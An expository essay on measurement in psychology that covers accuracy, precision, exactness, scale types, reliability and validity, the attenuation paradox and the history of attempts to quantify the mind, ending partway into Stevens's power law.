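# Exactness and Accuracy in Measuring the Mind

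## What measurement, accuracy and exactness mean

Psychological measurement assigns numbers to features of the mind, such as intelligence, memory, extraversion or the strength of a belief. Psychologists have done this since the nineteenth century with tests, ratings and judgements of sensation, and people who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something similar when they score a system's ability or understanding. People have long disagreed about how much can be learned from such numbers, partly because different fields use "accuracy", "precision" and even "measurement" in different senses.

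A paper in a leading scientific journal reported that lead had caused "the loss of 824,097,690 IQ points" by 2015. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, quote the sentence as an example of sensational talk about measurement in otherwise good science. An IQ score places a person's test performance relative to that of other people, with 100 as the average. For the lead figure to be true, lead must have lowered people's scores. A point lost by one person must also be the same size as a point lost by another, so that adding them makes sense, and the points must be units of something, presumably intelligence. The total must also be closer to 824,097,690 than to 824,097,691. This last condition is hard to meet because any such total depends on an estimate of the loss per person. An error of one per cent in that estimate changes the total by more than eight million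 points, so only the first of the nine digits is reliable.

### Attributes, measurands and constructs

An attribute is a feature in which people or systems can differ, such as length, loudness or reading ability. A measurand is the attribute that someone intends to measure, specified in advance. The word comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The field's standard dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), gives the example of a steel rod in its entry for *measurand*. The measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C, so the ruler gives the length of a slightly expanded rod. Physicists know how steel expands and can correct for the difference.

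Something similar happens when a tired child takes a reading test. The teacher wants to know how well the child reads on an ordinary day, but the score reflects how well the child read that morning. Unlike with steel, nobody has an equation to correct for tiredness. The problem is worse for the lead figure, because its measurand is the gap between people's actual scores and the scores they would have had without the lead, and the latter never existed.

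Reading ability is also a construct, meaning an attribute that nobody observes directly and that psychologists infer from behaviour with the help of a theory. Anxiety and intelligence are constructs too. *Measurement in Science*, a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites a textbook account on which a construct amounts to a hypothesis that various behaviours will correlate across people or respond alike to the same experimental treatment. If that hypothesis is false for anxiety, a single anxiety score may not describe a single attribute.

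The same survey distinguishes the reading of an instrument from the result of a measurement. Readings, such as the ticks on a multiple-choice questionnaire or the total of 31 right answers out of 40, are facts about a sheet of paper. A result is a claim about the object or person, normally with a unit and a statement of uncertainty, such as that the mass of an object is 20 grams, give or take 1, with a probability of 68 per cent. Getting from the reading to the result requires assumptions about the instrument, the surroundings and the attribute. A vague definition of the measurand adds uncertainty that better instruments do not remove.

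### Accuracy, trueness and precision

Suppose a man weighs exactly 70 kg and steps three times onto each of two bathroom scales. The first shows 73.1, 73.0 and 73.1. The second shows 68, 71 and 71.

The first scale has the better precision, which JCGM's entry *measurement precision* defines as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Imprecision is usually expressed as the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the repeated values scatter. The conditions matter because weighing a man repeatedly on the same scale within a minute is a much easier test than weighing him on different scales in different houses over a month.

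The second scale appears to have the better trueness. JCGM defines *measurement trueness* as the closeness between a reference value and the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements. Since nobody takes infinitely many, one can only estimate trueness. Systematic error reduces it by shifting every reading in the same direction, as the first scale's three extra kilograms do. Random error, which scatters readings in both directions, does not affect trueness.

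Accuracy is closeness to the true value of the measurand. JCGM's entry *measurement accuracy* applies the term to a single measured value. The second scale's reading of 68 kg is therefore inaccurate, because it is off by 2 kg, even though the scale's three readings average exactly 70 kg. The committee adds that one measurement can be more accurate than another, but accuracy itself has no numerical value.

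Outside the dictionary, people use "accuracy" more loosely, and two usages cause most of the confusion. Many writers call a set of measurements accurate when its average is close to the truth, even if the measurements scatter widely, which makes "accuracy" another word for trueness. JCGM advises against this. The international standard ISO 5725 calls a set of results accurate only if it is both true and precise. The second scale is accurate by the first definition but does poorly by the ISO one.

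All of these definitions depend on a true value, which nobody can know exactly for most attributes measured on a continuous scale. People estimate accuracy by comparing imperfect measurements with one another, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, those measurements might agree because they share a bias. Some metrologists and philosophers therefore define accuracy without true values, as the closeness of agreement among the values one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured, given the data and background knowledge. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, accommodates both views by defining accuracy through reference values, of which true values are one kind. The choice of definition hardly matters for a bathroom scale, which can be checked against a laboratory's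 standard weight, but it matters more for intelligence, because no laboratory has a standard for it.

### Exactness

Exactness is how finely someone states a result, as shown by the number of digits or the narrowness of the interval around the value. It is a property of the statement and is easy to achieve. If a bathroom scale displays weight to the gram but a second weighing differs by a kilogram, its results are exact but imprecise. A scale that displays only whole kilograms and shows 73 every time for a man who weighs 70 kg is precise, but it is rather inexact and also inaccurate. The nine digits of the lead figure show that somebody multiplied or added without rounding, and are no evidence about how closely a second study would agree with the first.

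A realistic interval would help, but metrologists have not agreed on what such an interval expresses. According to JCGM's minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee's two working groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people gave their opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds favoured the new wording, and half wanted more justification before forming an opinion, so some must have answered yes to both. The working group responsible for the vocabulary kept the old definition in its draft.

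### What the numbers carry

Numbers have more structure than many of the things people use them to describe. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, even though 60 is twice 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer twice the second. Equal differences remain equal after the conversion, so the steps from 20 to 30 °C and from 30 to 40 °C are both 18 °F.

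In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens used this kind of check to classify scales, and his classification is far more widely accepted than his very broad definition of measurement. It sorts scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information about the objects. The fewer such changes a scale permits, the more information its numbers carry.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers carry | Examples |
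|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-for-one swap of labels | Same or different | Species, treatment groups |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Hardness of minerals, letter grades |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Sizes of differences | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Differences and ratios | Length, mass, duration |

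Stevens later added absolute scales, which permit no change to the numbers. Counts belong on these scales, including the number of right answers on a test, but the same number can be only ordinal as a measure of the person's ability. Thirty right answers are exactly twice 15, but the person who gave 30 does not necessarily have twice the ability. Even the step from 15 to 16 right answers may not mark the same gain in ability as the step from 29 to 30.

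Metrologists and psychologists also use the word "quantity" differently. According to JCGM's entry *measurement*, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, but the committee counts ordinal properties as quantities, and the 2026 draft keeps that position. In disputes about the mind, the word usually has the stricter meaning of an attribute whose degrees add up as formal axioms specify, so that one can compare differences or ratios between them. An attribute that permits only ranking is not a quantity in this sense, even if people assign numerals to the ranks.

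Suppose a teacher grades six pupils' understanding of a passage as poor, fair or good. All three pupils in class A are graded fair. In class B, two are graded poor and one good. Which class has the higher average?

| Numbers for poor, fair, good | Average of class A | Average of class B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.67 | A |
| 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 66.67 | A |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 2.33 | B |

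The second row multiplies the first by ten and adds fifty. An interval scale allows this, and the averages change in the same way, so class A stays ahead. The third row keeps the order of the grades but changes the spacing, which puts class B ahead even though no pupil's grade has changed. If the grades are interval scores, with good as far above fair as fair is above poor, then class A has the higher average. If the teacher knows only the order, then scoring the grades 1, 2, 5 is as legitimate as scoring them 1, 2, 3, and the question of which class has the higher average has no answer.

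Comparisons that use only the order of the ratings do not depend on the numbers used as labels. The middle pupil is fair in class A and poor in class B under any labels that keep the order. Even a comparison of averages puts the same group ahead under all such labels when that group has at least as large a share of pupils at or above every rating, and a larger share at one or more. Here class A has more pupils at fair or above, but class B has more at good, so which class has the higher average depends on the spacing between the numbers.

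The lead figure is a sum of differences, so it needs at least an interval scale, on which the step from 70 to 71 is as large as the step from 130 to 131. If IQ scores only rank people, one could change the spacing between scores without changing anyone's rank and get a different total. Pedersen and colleagues raise a similar complaint about a report that cash recipients in lower-income countries "gained three times more happiness" than recipients in richer ones. They take the claim to require a ratio scale for happiness, and they find no evidence for one. Strictly, an interval scale would be enough, because moving the zero point doesn't change the ratio between two gains. Changing the spacing would change that ratio, however, so ranked answers alone can't justify the claim. Another of their examples, that Anna is ten times more extraverted than Debbie, really would require a ratio scale.

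### Reliability and validity

Psychologists seldom describe a test as precise or accurate, and speak instead of its reliability and validity. The epidemiologist Siamak Sabour treats the two pairs of terms as equivalent, writing of "reliability (precision) and validity (accuracy)". Streiner and Norman (2006), in *“Precision” and “Accuracy”*, object to equating precision with reliability and accuracy with validity. They argue that a precise scale can be unreliable in some circumstances and that an imprecise one can show good reliability.

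The definition of reliability makes it clear how that can happen. Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that is not random error:

reliability = variance of error-free scores ÷ (variance of error-free scores + variance of random error)

A test's precision depends on the size of its random error, while its reliability describes how well its scores distinguish the particular people tested despite that error. If a reading test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, its reliability is 81 ÷ (81 + 9), or 0.90, in a mixed school where the pupils' error-free scores have a standard deviation of 9. In a selected class where the error-free scores have a standard deviation of only 3, the reliability falls to 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 0.50. The test is equally precise in both groups, but the pupils in the selected class are more alike. A less precise test, with an error of 6 points,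 would still have a reliability of 0.90 in a population whose error-free scores have a standard deviation of 18.

Some theories define validity as whether a test measures what its users take it to measure, and others as whether it supports the conclusions they draw from it. For equipment, validity is roughly the same as accuracy. The Australian Institute of Sport's testing guidance describes a valid method as one whose results are similar to established or known values. A stopwatch can be checked this way against a better clock, but anxiety has no known values to check a test against. Streiner and Norman call the equation of validity with accuracy outdated, because validity concerns what one may conclude about a person from a test result. On their view, a single score can support one conclusion but not another, even though its closeness to a true value would be the same in both cases.

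Prediction alone does not establish validity either. Pedersen and colleagues imagine a survey that asks only how many Beach Boys records people have bought. The answers would probably correlate with age, and hence with arthritis and heart disease, but nobody would conclude that they measure an attribute called Beach Boys health. Two measures that rise and fall together may also measure different things. For example, the weight of a pile of identical blocks is exactly proportional to its height.

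Mistakes of this kind have done practical harm. For decades, researchers compared police line-up methods using a measure called "probative value", and concluded that witnesses should see suspects one after another instead of side by side. This conclusion shaped US Department of Justice guidelines, and by 2013 a third of American police precincts had adopted sequential line-ups. Later researchers found a fault in the measure that calculating it to more decimal places would not have exposed. They turned to signal detection theory, which measures a witness's ability to tell the guilty from the innocent separately from their readiness to pick anyone at all, and the supposed advantage of sequential line-ups did not hold up.

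Rounding the lead figure cannot settle whether exact numbers about the mind can be accurate at all, and if so, under what conditions. The figure also leaves open whether a science of the mind needs such numbers.

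## How a more exact measurement can be less accurate

A result can have more digits, a narrower interval or closer agreement between repetitions and still be further from the truth. The instrument may be biased, or the person reporting the result may have made the interval too narrow. The makers of a test may have left out part of what they set out to measure, or the definition of the quantity being measured may be too loose for the extra digits to mean anything. Only some of these cases are trade-offs, in which getting more of one good thing requires giving up some of another.

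### Bias and scatter

Suppose a pupil's true reading score is 100. Test A has no bias, but its results scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 6 points. Test B's results average 8 points too high, with a standard deviation of only 1 point. Anyone who judged the tests by how closely their repeated results agree would choose B.

Statisticians often combine the two kinds of error in the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the results and the truth:

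mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each error is the test's constant bias plus a random deviation from the test's own average. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice their product. The deviations average zero, so the product does too, and the average squared error is the bias squared plus the average squared deviation.

| Test | Bias | Standard deviation | Error, one sitting | Error, average of 25 sittings |
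|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 36 | 1.44 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 65 | 64.04 |

Averaging 25 independent results divides the variance by 25 but leaves the bias unchanged. Test A's typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) falls from 6 points to 1.2, while test B's stays at about 8. A psychologist who knew only the scatter of test B's results would report about 108, give or take 0.4. No real pupil could sit a test 25 times without remembering the passages, but averaging over many pupils has the same effect. If ten thousand pupils took test B, their average would be very stable and 8 points too high.

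Physicists have made errors of this kind too. In 1929 Edwin Hubble put the expansion rate of the universe at 500 kilometers per second per megaparsec, give or take 60. *The Rationale for Precision Measurements* (2000), a commentary on an essay by the physicist G. Feinberg, contrasts this with a later figure of 75, give or take 25. Feinberg observed that physicists' estimates had become more precise over time, but that they had tended to underestimate their errors.

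A test with no bias and little scatter would be better than both A and B, but statisticians sometimes accept bias in order to reduce scatter. Suppose a teacher moves each of test A's scores halfway towards the class average, which halves their standard deviation to 3. A pupil whose true score is 4 points above the average will then score 2 points too low on average, and the mean squared error for that pupil falls from 36 to 4 + 9, or 13. For a pupil 20 points above the average, the bias is 10 points and the error rises to 109. Even for the first pupil, the adjustment helps only if scores are averaged over six sittings or fewer, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the bias.

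### Narrower answers

If the United Nations had between 140 and 150 members in 1987, then it also had between 50 and 300, but the reverse doesn't follow. So when one person answers one question, narrowing the interval can never make the answer more likely to be true, and usually makes it less likely. This is a trade-off because people who ask for estimates want them to be both narrow and true.

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three experiments on how people weigh exactness against accuracy, in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), an early report of the project, describes one version of the task. Participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for the amount of federal spending on education. One aide had answered $20 to 40 billion and the other $18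 to 20 billion, and the senator later learned that the actual figure was $22.5 billion. Participants then chose which aide they would rather consult in future.

In the best-known result, respondents were told that the United Nations had 159 members, and 90 per cent preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300", although only the second interval contains the right answer. Yaniv and Foster explained such preferences with a model that adds two considerations. One is informativeness, which falls as the interval widens. The other is what they call normalized error, the distance from the middle of the interval to the truth divided by the interval's width. This is 14 ÷ 10, or 1.4, for "140–150" and 16 ÷ 250, or 0.06, for "50–300". The wide interval has a much smaller error, but respondents found it too uninformative. The support for the model comes from the whole pattern of rankings rather than from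 this example, because the middle of the narrow interval is also slightly closer to 159, and some respondents may have preferred it for that reason.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group chose among scales marked in, for example, centuries, decades or single years, and answered as if a friend had asked in conversation. Their intervals contained the truth 55 per cent of the time, or 46 per cent excluding answers that covered the whole range. Another group had to give intervals that they were 95 per cent sure contained the truth. These intervals were not significantly wider, and they contained the truth 43 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, the median member of this group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide. For example, an estimate of 200 to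 260 million for the population of the United States would have widened to a range from below zero to 740 million.

Yaniv and Foster argue that people sacrifice accuracy to say something useful. This explanation fits the conversational group better than the group explicitly told to be right 95 per cent of the time, whose members may simply have been overconfident. Still, people gave wider intervals where they made larger errors, and an error was typically about as large as the interval was wide. A listener could therefore use an interval's width to estimate the error roughly, but could not be sure that the truth lay inside the interval.

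Whether narrower answers are less accurate also depends on whether one compares people or questions. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* reports five experiments in which people who gave narrower intervals were right less often. But questions that received narrower intervals were answered correctly more often, presumably because people give narrow answers to easy questions and get them right.

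Later experiments gave people full control over the width of their answers. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people reporting from memory adjust this width to balance accuracy against informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that this balance breaks down when people know little. Any answer wide enough for them to feel confident in would be too vague to give, so they often gave a narrower one, with less confidence than they wanted. When "don't know" was an option, they could choose it instead. Tests that leave out this option may therefore collect answers that are more exact than people's knowledge.

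In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that having to estimate probabilities as numbers made respondents more overconfident, mainly the poorer assessors. But decision makers who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

Rounding is one remedy, but it discards information. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* considers a forecaster who thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, but is tempted to say "10 per cent" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming immodest. The essay recommends giving the 12 per cent figure and saying separately how firm it is. This advice covers what to report, not whether the forecaster's own credence is a single number or a range.

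### Narrower tests

Psychologists can usually make a test more reliable by making its items more alike, but beyond a certain point the scores may correspond less well to the ability the test is meant to measure. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Harold Gulliksen and Ledyard Tucker had described it in the 1940s, according to Engelhard's *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (1993).

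If we measured how high people can jump by setting up twenty bars, all at 1.20 metres, a perfectly consistent jumper would clear either all of them or none. The count would be completely reliable, but it would only separate people who can jump 1.20 metres from people who can't. If people's jumps varied a little between attempts, someone who can just manage the height might clear eleven bars and a better jumper seventeen, so the count would distinguish more people. Tucker showed mathematically that the same is true of test items.

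Suppose that a test has twenty items, that half of the population would pass each one, and that ability follows a bell curve. If the answers to any two items correlate at 0.16, then under a standard model of test answers the reliability is 0.79, and the scores correlate with ability at about 0.89. If the items are perfectly consistent, the reliability is 1 but the correlation with ability is only 0.80. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* points out that a test's scores cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of their reliability. The first test nearly reaches its limit of 0.89, while the second falls well short of its limit of 1.

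Setting the bars at different heights largely solves the problem, because even perfectly consistent jumpers then get different counts. Lord also argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) that people exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude testing. The usual correlation coefficient assumes a straight-line relationship. The paradox shrank but did not disappear with a coefficient that allows for a curve. Gulliksen left the paradox out of his 1950 textbook, and later textbooks did the same, according to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*. The psychologist Joel Michell has since built a different paradox on the useful part that error plays in such models, to challenge the claim that they measure quantities.

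Spreading out the difficulty does not help when the items have become too alike in content. An anxiety questionnaire might ask about worry, sleep, a racing heart and avoiding people. If its makers keep only the items that correlate best with one another, they may end up with ten questions about worry. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, gives two formulas that show the effect. Here *k* is the number of items, *r* is the average correlation between items, and *v* is the average correlation between an item and some outside outcome, such as days of sick leave:

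alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

correlation of the total score with the outcome = *kv* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha, or Cronbach's alpha, is the most common index of reliability. For ten items that each correlate with the outcome at 0.2, the formulas give these values:

| Average correlation between items | Alpha | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
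| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

As the items become more alike, each one repeats more of what the others measure, so the total predicts less. Part of the apparent conflict between reliability and prediction comes from using alpha as the index of reliability. *Measurement versus prediction* explains that alpha is usually lower than the true reliability, so a questionnaire with varied items may be more reliable than its alpha suggests.

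A questionnaire on dental technicians' attitudes to environmentally friendly work shows how this loss of accuracy can happen. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory 'Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice' (KAP) Scale* reports an alpha of 0.984 for the attitude items, and cautions that such a high value may mean that the items overlap. The researchers had removed four negatively worded items that fitted poorly with the rest. Those four were about the cost and practical burden of working this way, which is surely part of a technician's attitude to it. Such choices seem to be common. *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions* (2020) concludes that test makers choose reliability over validity in most of these conflicts, even though they officially rank validity higher.

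Lee Cronbach, after whom alpha is named, and Goldine Gleser described a broader form of the problem in 1957. A tester with an hour can ask many questions about one trait or a few questions about each of several. Cronbach and Gleser used "bandwidth" for the breadth of a measure and "fidelity" for its dependability. The German version of a questionnaire on social functioning in schizophrenia has a five-item scale for withdrawal, with an alpha of only 0.59. *Validation of the German Version of the Social Functioning Scale (SFS)* attributes this to the scale having few items that cover varied content, and mentions the usual remedy of adding more. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, about fourteen items of the same kind would bring the alpha to 0.80. The trade-off therefore applies when the length of a test is fixed, and patients' time and patience limit that length.

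The choice between a broad and a narrow measure depends on what the tester wants to predict. According to the *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma* entry in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, broad measures such as general cognitive ability predict broad outcomes such as overall job performance moderately well, but predictions are best when the measure is as specific as the outcome. *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection* questions the assumption, held by many personnel specialists, that narrower traits are always better.

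### The temperature of a glass of water

No definition of a quantity to be measured is complete, and metrologists call the resulting uncertainty definitional uncertainty. The JCGM's guide to uncertainty gives the example of the speed of sound in dry air of a stated composition, at a temperature of 273.15 kelvin and a stated pressure. Because the temperature is given to two decimal places, it could be up to 0.005 kelvin higher or lower, which would change the speed, about 331 metres per second, by up to about 3 millimetres per second. A laboratory that reported the speed to a tenth of a millimetre per second would be giving digits that the definition does not determine. This is a limit rather than a trade-off, because nobody gains anything from the extra digits.

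In *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, the philosopher Teller makes the more radical argument that the phrase "the temperature of the water in this glass" does not pick out any exact value. Anyone who calls a reading accurate to within a tenth of a degree assumes that it does. But the water is slightly warmer in some places than in others. One could define its temperature by the average energy of its molecules, but that average fluctuates, and the definition is a simplification. The units have similar problems. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero, a temperature that nothing can reach. Even "mass" means different things in Newton's theory, in relativity and in quantum field theory, and a future theory may change the meaning again.

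Teller claims that our words do not refer to any exact value in nature, though he does not deny that such values exist. Much as in his other cases, "the time at which John arrived home" does not name an exact moment. A camera might show John turning off his car at 4:59:32, crossing the threshold at 5:00:02 and hanging up his hat at 5:00:05. Five o'clock is the best answer for nearly every purpose, and an answer in milliseconds would be no more accurate.

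Teller rejects replacing the exact value with an interval that contains every value the description allows, because no definite interval exists. For the speed of sound, one would have to choose a kind of average speed, and nothing in nature determines which one. For the units and for concepts such as mass, nobody knows the range of better definitions that future theories might supply.

His own solution keeps the ordinary notion of accuracy but treats it as an idealization, a description that is strictly false but harmless to use. Borrowing from the philosopher Eran Tal, he argues that scientists should rely on it only if different instruments agree within their stated uncertainties and those uncertainties come from good theoretical models of how each instrument works. They can then safely proceed as if the water had one exact temperature. He regards this as a sensible form of realism.

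A traditional realist, who thinks that measurement estimates properties that exist independently of us, could reply that Teller has found a fault in the description, not in the notion of a true value. The water has some definite distribution of heat however loosely we talk about it, and "the average temperature of the water at noon" is already more specific than "its temperature". Many claims about accuracy are also true however we fill in the details. If every reasonable candidate for the true value lies between 20.2 and 20.3 °C, then a result of 20.4 is more accurate than one of 25, and we don't need to say exactly where the range of candidates ends. This reply works well for the glass of water but is less convincing for units and theoretical concepts, where Teller's point is that nobody can list the candidates.

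Teller confines his argument to physical quantities but expects most of it to carry over to the life and social sciences, where the practical stakes are higher. The candidates for the water's temperature differ by a fraction of a degree, but "reading ability" could mean reading stories or instructions, aloud or silently, quickly or thoroughly, and a pupil who does well on one may do badly on another. The range of values that the definition leaves open for one pupil may be as wide as the differences between pupils.

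### How exact a result should be

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that an educated person looks for only as much exactness as the nature of each subject allows. He thought it as foolish to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician as to demand proofs from an orator. The psychologist Edwin Boring made a similar point about mental tests in *The Logic of the Normal Law of Error in Mental Measurement* (1920). Some of his colleagues assumed that abilities follow the bell curve and used that assumption to turn rankings into equal units. Boring objected that if psychologists cannot say exactly what an ability is, mathematics cannot add the missing exactness afterwards.

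Florida once treated an IQ of 70 as a fixed cutoff, so a defendant who scored 71 could not argue that intellectual disability ruled out a death sentence. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held in *Hall v. Florida* that the state had to allow for the test's margin of error. In *Does it Matter if Psychological Attributes Do Not Vary as Quantities?* (2018), the psychometrician Barrett thinks this does not go far enough, because calculating a margin of error requires assuming that intelligence comes in equal units. He would ask expert witnesses to explain what observable difference in intelligence separates a score of 65 from one of 75. If they can't, he thinks psychologists can defend only rough orderings with fuzzy boundaries.

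Philosophers of science, most famously Karl Popper, have stressed that exact claims have the advantage of being easier to refute. Any rise in scores is consistent with the theory that tutoring improves reading, but a gain of 2 points counts against a theory that predicts a gain of 5. Feinberg makes the same point about physics, where exact predictions make it relatively easy to notice that either the theory or the measurement is wrong. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals, and the discrepancy led to the discovery of argon.

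Boring could accept all of this, because he was criticizing how results are reported, not how predictions are made. An exact prediction is useful because someone will check it. Readers mostly rely on an exact result without checking it, and nobody can check the last digits of the lead figure. Checking also requires theories that predict particular numbers, and social science has few of them, a point conceded in the commentary on Feinberg.

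Where such a prediction exists, the test with the smallest mean squared error may not be the best one for checking it. Suppose a psychologist gives one pupil the same test before and after tutoring to see whether the score rises by 5 points. Test B's bias adds 8 points to both scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. With test A, the standard deviation of the difference is about 8.5 points, too large to distinguish a gain of 5 points from a gain of 2.

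## The case that a science of mind needs numbers

Some claims, such as that tutoring raises reading scores by 5 points, can't be checked without numbers, and many scientists have held that a psychology without numbers would not be a science. The psychologist Joel Michell, who rejects this view, calls it the quantitative imperative. In *Thorndike's Credo* he complains that psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, took it for granted, although their data were not enough to show that mental tests measured anything. Defenders of the imperative did give reasons, however, and some of the later ones are much better than the early slogans.

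### Kant, Kelvin and Thorndike

In *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), Immanuel Kant claimed that a study of nature is proper science only to the extent that it contains mathematics. His model was Newton's theory of gravitation. Chemists of his time knew some quantitative facts, such as the ratios in which substances react, but only from experience, and they could not derive them from the nature of matter. Kant therefore denied that chemistry was proper science, and he thought psychology was even further from it.

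Scholars disagree about why Kant denied that psychology could be a proper science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Science*, older commentators thought his reason was that mental events are ordered only in time, which has one dimension and so gives mathematics too little to work with. More recent commentators think the obstacle was a lack of genuine laws. Introspection might show that one idea regularly follows another, but Kant wanted stronger evidence, such as successful predictions. On this reading, a psychologist could answer Kant by finding a law and testing it. Kant also held that warmth and colour come in continuous degrees, which we can imagine fading to nothing. Kraus, in *Quantifying inner experience?* (2016), argues that Kant's principles do apply to inner experience, contrary to the view that he left no room for quantities in psychology.

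The best-known statement of the need for numbers comes from the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in *Electrical Units of Measurement*, an 1883 lecture to civil engineers. He told them that if you cannot express what you are speaking about in numbers, "your knowledge is of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". His example was the hardness of minerals. Diamond cuts ruby and ruby cuts quartz, so mineralogists could rank them, but they had no numerical measure of hardness. They also did not understand exactly what hardness was or how it related to a material's elasticity and strength.

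Thomson contrasted this with electrical resistance, which he called a subtle quality and very hard to define. Ten years earlier, he doubted that professors knew the resistance of even one in a hundred of their coils. By 1883 every telegraph clerk could measure resistance more accurately than most people would measure ten feet of wire. Once physicists had a unit, they could also check it, and they found that the British Association's standard was off by about 1.3 per cent. This example is encouraging for psychologists, since nobody can see resistance either. But resistances connected in a row add up, and nobody had found anything similar for hardness. Thomson advised looking for a unit, but that does not guarantee that one exists.

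The American psychologist Edward Thorndike came closer to offering a guarantee. "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount," he wrote in 1918, in a passage reprinted in *The Hunt for the Correct Quotation* (Linacre, 2000). In 1939 William McCall added that anything that exists in amount can be measured. Thorndike knew how difficult this was in practice. In 1904 he criticized a researcher named Rice for treating all 50 of his test words as equal, in a passage that appears in *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria* (Thorndike and Linacre, 2000). He conceded that the mental sciences often had no standard units, but thought that their task was to devise ways of measuring anyway. His slogan, though, relies on an ambiguity in "amount", which can mean a quantity measured in units or only a degree that can be ranked. Reading ability certainly comes in degrees, but so did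 the hardness of Thomson's minerals, which could be ranked without being measured in units.

In *Psychological Measurements* (1893), the psychologist Scripture argued that physicists also measure by comparing sensations. A mark on a thermometer records where the mercury once stood, and anyone who reads the temperature judges that two lengths look the same. Astronomers who timed the passage of stars had to correct for differences between observers, so a psychological measurement helped to fix the length of the second. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks subjective judgements have no place in exact science, but it does not show that sensations have units. The person reading the thermometer uses a sensation to learn the length of the mercury, and lengths can be added together regardless of who observes them.

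### Fechner's law

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, had already proposed a mathematical law of sensation in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). He started from a finding by the physiologist Ernst Weber. If someone holding 100 grams notices the difference when the weight increases by 2 grams, then someone holding 1,000 grams needs about 20 more. The just noticeable difference, meaning the smallest change that a person can reliably detect, is a constant fraction of the starting intensity:

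Δ*I* ÷ *I* = *k*

Here *I* is the intensity of the stimulus, Δ*I* is the just noticeable difference and *k* is a constant that depends on the sense. Weber's ratio is roughly constant at moderate intensities but not at very faint ones. An experimenter can test this without measuring any sensation, because *I* and Δ*I* are physical quantities and the observer only has to say whether two stimuli differ.

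Fechner then assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. Let *I*₀ be the faintest stimulus that a person can detect. Each noticeable step multiplies the intensity by 1 + *k*, so after *n* steps the intensity is:

*I* = *I*₀(1 + *k*)ⁿ

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives the number of steps:

*n* = log(*I* ÷ *I*₀) ÷ log(1 + *k*)

If all the steps are equal, then the sensation *S* is proportional to *n*. Since log(1 + *k*) is a constant, one can combine it with the size of a step into a single constant *c*, and the result is Fechner's law:

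*S* = *c* log(*I* ÷ *I*₀)

If *k* is 0.1, doubling the intensity of a sound takes about 7.3 steps, whether the sound starts soft or loud. Multiplying the intensity by 10 takes about 24 steps, and multiplying it by 100 takes about 48.

Only the first of this law's two premises is an experimental result, although the law looks like the kind that Kant thought psychology lacked. Fechner could count the noticeable steps between two tones, but he assumed that the steps were equal increases in sensation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that nobody had said what such an equality would mean.

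### Stevens's power law

In the 1950s S. S. Stevens, whose classification of scales psychologists still use, tried asking people directly how strong their sensations were. In his method of magnitude estimation, an experimenter might play a tone and tell the listener to call its loudness 10. The listener then gives numbers to other tones in proportion, such as 20 for one that sounds twice as loud and 5 for one that sounds half as loud. Stevens found that the average answers fit a power law:

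*S* = *aI*ᵇ

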